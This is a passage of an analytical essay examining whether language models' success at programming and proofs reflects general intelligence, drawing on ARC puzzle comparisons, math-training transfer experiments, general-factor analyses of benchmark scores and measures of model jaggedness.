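Beger and colleagues made the most direct comparison. About 7% of people's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with 27% of o3's. The researchers could not classify the rules for another 19% of people's correct grids because the rules were missing or unclear. If all of those grids had come with unintended or wrong rules, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, but it shows how much the comparison depends on missing data. The original study also collected no rules from people who got the grid wrong.

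The people saw the puzzles as coloured images, while the models in this comparison received them as numbers. Nobody has checked whether people given the puzzles as text would also look for patterns in the numbers. But even when both had found the intended rule, people's descriptions of it referred more often to objects and shapes, while the models' descriptions referred more often to cells, rows and values.

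The other studies provide less evidence about people. Two or three members of the *PotARCin* team usually tried each new puzzle, and the team kept it if at least one of them solved it. This shows that the puzzles are solvable, but not how many people would pass all five tests. Mondorf's group compared models only with one another. Answering the objection fairly would require giving people and machines the same extended tests. So far, the evidence that people take fewer shortcuts comes mainly from one set of simple puzzles.

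### Controls for a better study

None of these studies deals with memory, wrong rules and faulty checking all at once. A good study could combine their methods as follows:

1. Write new problems after the models' training has ended, and keep them private. Include old problems and altered versions of both, so that a drop in accuracy can be traced to memory or to difficulty.
2. Change the format as well, for instance by replacing digits with symbols, and check that the change does not make the problems harder for people.
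3. Give each problem several hidden test cases, including some on which the most likely shortcuts give the wrong answer.
4. Pair each problem with one that looks different but has the same rule, and another that looks similar but has a different rule. Write down the expected change in behaviour before running any model.
5. Ask for the rule as well as the answer, and test whether the system can use the rule in other ways.
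6. Try the checker on correct solutions of different kinds and on deliberately wrong ones. Have experts review any formal statements.
7. Repeat each test, with equal limits on attempts and computing.
8. Give people the same problems in the same format, and collect their rules for wrong answers as well as right ones.

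## Does skill at programs and proofs go with general intelligence?

Even if a study with all these controls showed that a model really can write programs and prove theorems, the argument from 2021 would need to connect success in these domains to general intelligence. Training on programs and proofs might make a model better at other things, or models that are good at programs and proofs might tend to be good at other things, whatever the cause.

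Researchers can test whether training transfers by training copies of one model differently and comparing them. Comparing the scores of many models can show whether abilities go together, but not why. A company that trains its models hard on both law and programming will get models that are good at both, even if neither kind of training helps with the other.

### Does mathematical training improve other abilities?

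Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion weights, only on mathematics, using the same problems for each copy. Some copies learned to imitate a larger model's correct solutions (supervised fine-tuning). Another learned by reinforcement learning, writing its own solutions and receiving a reward when the final answer was right.

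The researchers then gave the models 12 tests. Four were in mathematics, and four required reasoning in other areas: science, programming, planning and medicine. The last four required little reasoning and covered tasks such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation. The table shows average accuracy, calculated from the individual test scores.

| Tests | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
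|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Other reasoning | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Other reasoning, without the planning test | 36.6% | 37.5% | 46.2% |
| Little reasoning | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

Reinforcement learning improved results in all three groups. In programming, it raised accuracy from 29.7% to 40.6%, whereas imitation lowered it to 21.9%. Mathematical training can therefore help with programming, but in this experiment this depended on the training method.

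The planning test accounts for much of the improvement in other reasoning. The original model got 10.7% on it, and the version trained by reinforcement learning got 65.4%. Without this test, the gain from reinforcement learning is about 10 points instead of 21, and the gain from imitation nearly disappears. The original model had no training in following instructions, so it may have failed partly by giving answers in the wrong format. A similar problem may explain some of the losses. After imitation, accuracy at detecting made-up information fell from 35.7% to 2.3%, a score so low that formatting errors seem a more likely cause than lost knowledge.

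Huan and colleagues summarise transfer with an index:

transfer = average relative gain on other tests / average relative gain in mathematics

For reinforcement learning, the index was about 80% for other reasoning and 29% for the tests that need little reasoning. However, the index shows the direction of transfer more reliably than its size, because relative gains are large on any test where the original model did badly. Going from 10.7% to 65.4% on the planning test is a relative gain of 511%, while going from 42.6% to 57.7% on the science test is a gain of 35%. Without the planning test, the first index falls to about 15%. The second falls to about 5% without the conversation test, on which accuracy rose from 10.0% to 28.2%. The index can also be very large when a model barely improves at mathematics. For example, it was 741.5% for another imitation-trained copy, which learned from solutions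 without long written reasoning.

The researchers also examined more than 20 reasoning models from other groups. Most models that had improved at mathematics did not improve at other tasks, but those trained with reinforcement learning consistently transferred more of their gains. These models also differ in size, architecture and training data, so the experiment with copies of one model is better evidence about the training method.

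One proposed explanation is that imitation changes the model's internal representations more than reinforcement learning does. On mathematics problems, the average shift was 19.2 after imitation and 8.5 after reinforcement learning. But on tests that need little reasoning, the shifts were almost the same, at 38.2 and 36.9, although accuracy was 21.1% and 53.2% respectively. As with the earlier measurements of MAML networks, the size of the change does not show whether it was useful.

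The study also doesn't show that mathematics is special. To test that, researchers would have to train another copy of the model by reinforcement learning on, say, medical questions and see whether it improved just as broadly. The study used ordinary math problems with short final answers, so training on formal proofs might have different effects. A good test for programming would be to train two models from scratch on the same amount of data, one with code and one without, and compare them on tasks that involve no code. Comparing commercial models would not be enough, since they differ in far more than the amount of code in their training data.

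### Do models that do well on one test do well on others?

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed a single underlying ability, g, to explain the pattern. Researchers now look for the same pattern in language models, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test.

The simplest method is principal component analysis. Suppose many models take the same five tests. Each score is first converted to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average for that test. The first principal component is the weighted sum of these scores that varies most from model to model:

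G = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + w₄z₄ + w₅z₅

where the squares of the weights add up to 1. If every pair of tests has the same correlation r, and r is not negative, the component captures this share of the variation in K tests:

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

With five unrelated tests, the first principal component captures 20% of the variance in scores. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.8, it captures 84%, so a single number keeps most of the information in the five scores. Factor analysis is a related method that separates what the tests share from what is specific to each one.

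Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, applied factor analysis to the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. Many models on the website they used were slight variations of one another, so they first removed near-duplicates. The correlations between tests were all positive, averaging 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores, compared with 40% to 50% for people.

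A mathematics test combining statistics, abstract algebra and econometrics had the strongest correlation with the general factor, at 0.96. This is some of the best evidence that mathematical skill goes with broader ability in language models. But nine of the 12 tests came from the same collection of multiple-choice exams, which may have made them more alike. Ilić and Gignac avoided calling the factor "artificial general intelligence", partly because none of the tests measured spatial ability. They also left open whether the models had intelligence or only achievement, meaning learned expertise.

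Studies with other tests have mostly found something similar. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) examined 156 models on ten popular benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation. It concluded that many benchmarks measure much the same thing. An earlier study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), instead found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. It covered only 29 models, and the average correlation was 0.56, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

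The research group Epoch AI sorted benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, then compared how they rank models. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. So a model's rank on a mathematics or coding benchmark predicts its rank on other kinds of benchmark fairly well. Partly because of this agreement, Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

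None of this shows that models which are good at programs and proofs learn new tasks from fewer examples. The 12 tests in the study of 591 models include no formal proofs, and none requires a model to learn an unfamiliar skill during the test. Nearly all the benchmarks in these studies have answers that a computer can mark, so a general factor drawn from them may be a poor measure of ability at work that is harder to mark, such as managing people or deciding which question to investigate.

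### Why do the scores go together?

Newer models tend to be better at everything. If a sample includes weak models from 2019 and strong ones from 2025, almost any two benchmarks will rank them similarly, even if the two abilities are unrelated. Epoch AI warns that differences in release date and training compute can raise the correlations between benchmark scores.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove the effect of time from the scores of 19 models on five tests, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Before the adjustment, the first component captured 90% of the variation. Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each test's scores by release date and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. The first component still captured 77% of the variation in these adjusted scores.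 Adjusted scores for programming and school arithmetic correlated at 0.90, while those for school arithmetic and science correlated at 0.47.

Release date evidently explains some of the general factor, but not most of it. Two models released in the same month may differ greatly in size and training compute, and the bigger one will often do better on every test. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the number of weights and the general factor, with the steepest gains up to about ten billion weights. Models also learn from much of the same text, using similar methods. Any of these shared causes can produce a correlation that remains after adjusting for date.

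When Krakauer removed the first component, seven of the ten correlations between tests became negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as a sign of specialised abilities hidden beneath the general one, but the calculation itself produces negative correlations. If five tests have equal weights in the first component and equal correlations with one another, removing it leaves every pair with a correlation of exactly −0.25. The weights here were nearly equal, so the negative average is not evidence of specialisation. The more interesting result is that competition mathematics still had a clear positive correlation with science (0.59), as did school arithmetic with programming (0.53).

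The paper's title refers to a decline in the first component's share, from 92% among models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among models released from September 2024 onwards. The later group contained only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to confirm a change. By then, models were also scoring close to the maximum on some of the tests. When strong models all score about 95%, small errors affect their ranking much more, and correlations tend to fall.

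Psychologists have had a similar argument about people. A general factor can come from one underlying ability, but it can also appear when tests draw on overlapping sets of many small abilities. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two similar possibilities for AI. In a "deep" world, one ability underlies many tasks, and improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

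In the same analysis, the first component captured about half the variation in Epoch's data. Models scored high on a second, much smaller component if they were good at using computers to carry out long tasks but worse at vision and very hard mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The second component was only borderline significant, but it is slight evidence for the contingent view and suggests that programs and proofs should not be treated as a single skill.

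Epoch AI suggests testing the two views with a new benchmark that measures something unusual. If models' scores on it matched their general capability, that would support the deep view. But it is hard to know what is unusual for a model when its training data are secret. A developer could run a cleaner experiment by training several models of equal size with equal compute, each on a different mixture of subjects. If the models' strengths mostly followed their training, that would support the contingent view.

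### Are programs and proofs unusually easy to train for?

Szegedy argued that a machine able to reason in virtually any area of mathematics would have general intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation's account of recent progress suggests a less impressive explanation for success in mathematics. *ARC Prize 2025* states that AI reasoning systems can reliably automate a type of task under two conditions:

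1. The model learned enough about the subject in pre-training.
2. The task gives feedback that a computer can verify.

Programming and mathematics meet both conditions unusually well. Models' training data includes a great deal of both, and because answers can be checked automatically, developers can have a model attempt huge numbers of problems and train it on the solutions that pass. Success in these two fields may therefore overstate a model's ability at other tasks.

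The foundation said the successes of 2025, including a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, were in domains broader than anything earlier language models could handle but still "relatively narrow". On this account, further progress depends partly on how much people are willing to spend on collecting knowledge and building ways to check answers. This resembles Epoch's contingent world, in which developers have to pay for each improvement.

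The reinforcement-learning results from Huan's group are some evidence against the strongest form of this view, because rewarding correct mathematics also improved programming and science. The later AI proofs of open problems are weaker evidence either way, since the foundation's account predicts success in mathematics.

The account is also hard to refute unless someone can measure "enough" knowledge in advance. Otherwise, one can wait to see whether a model succeeds at a task and then conclude that its training did or did not cover the subject. A fair test would be to predict from the training data which subjects a model should be able to handle, then check the prediction. The foundation also says that people's reasoning is not bound to knowledge in the way that models' reasoning is. That seems too strong, since a good lawyer may reason badly about an engineering problem for lack of knowledge.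 People probably need less knowledge than models do, but the difference is one of degree.

### Is doing many things well already general intelligence?

Some researchers would call current models generally intelligent, though they do not all mean the same thing by it. In the statistical sense, general intelligence is the tendency for scores on different tests to rise and fall together. Krakauer concludes that AI models have general intelligence in this strict sense. A group of weak models could meet this standard as easily as a group of strong ones, and researchers have found such a general factor in mice, dogs and deer. Krakauer does not think that AI is heading towards artificial general intelligence, and suggests discussing the number of separate dimensions in a system's abilities instead.

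As Krakauer recounts, Bubeck and colleagues argued in 2023 that GPT-4 showed a form of general intelligence because it could solve new problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. This argument from breadth has since become stronger. DeepMind's AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else, while today one model can write software, answer medical questions and prove theorems. Even if its developers had to train each ability separately, the model has them all, and that matters more to most users than how it got them.

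A broad range of skills does not answer Chollet's objection that developers can produce skill with training data, because they can produce many skills the same way. Much of the disagreement is about what "general intelligence" should mean. The best models of 2026 have a strong claim to it if it means doing many familiar kinds of work well, but a long list of abilities is not enough if it also means learning unfamiliar kinds efficiently.

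ARC Prize (2025) quotes Chollet's practical standard that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By this standard, a system's weaknesses matter as much as its strengths.

### How uneven are the models?

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, call a model "jagged" if its strengths and weaknesses differ from those of people. For each task, they calculate

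z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

and limit the result to between −3 and 3, so that one extreme score does not dominate. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of z across tasks. A model that is equally far above or below people on everything has an index of zero.

They illustrate it with two of Google's models. One test is the AIME, an American school mathematics competition scored out of 15, and the other is the first version of Chollet's grid puzzles.

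| Model | Mathematics, z | Grid puzzles, z | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better than the average contestant in mathematics but worse than the average person on the puzzles. The newer model improved mainly on the puzzles, so its index was lower.

Morris and colleagues present this only as an illustration, and two tasks are too few to describe a model. The scores also have different human baselines, since AIME contestants are much better at mathematics than most people. Both models would look more uneven if compared with the general public. With these human averages, no model can score above 2.50 in mathematics or 1.57 on the puzzles, so the gap has to narrow as a model approaches perfect scores on both.

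More recent evidence comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), which estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they ask agents to do, so the figures do not isolate improvements in the agents.

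Success also varied greatly by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code to run trained models and serve them to users. The low success rate on this coding work is a problem for any simple claim that AI has mastered programming. The gap also complicates the idea that models do best where a computer can check the answer, because much of the code for serving models can be tested automatically, while recognising trouble in a training run seems to require more judgement. But the coding tasks may have been harder, and the figures do not show how people would have done on the same assignments.

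Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) describes a sharper contrast between programming and learning. In MirrorCode, AI systems work for weeks at a time to rebuild real programs from scratch, some with tens of thousands of lines of code. The best model scored 56%. In EBR-bench, models repeatedly play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, and Epoch had so far found "little evidence of AI learning from experience".

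GPT-5.6 Sol scored low on ARC-AGI-3 in the same period partly because its harness discarded its reasoning, so a model's memory could also affect its results on the board game. OpenAI's later models also became much better at learning unfamiliar games. Even so, the July results show that models could be very good at programming and still gain little from repeated practice at an unfamiliar game, so whether a system improves with experience has to be measured separately from its programming skill.
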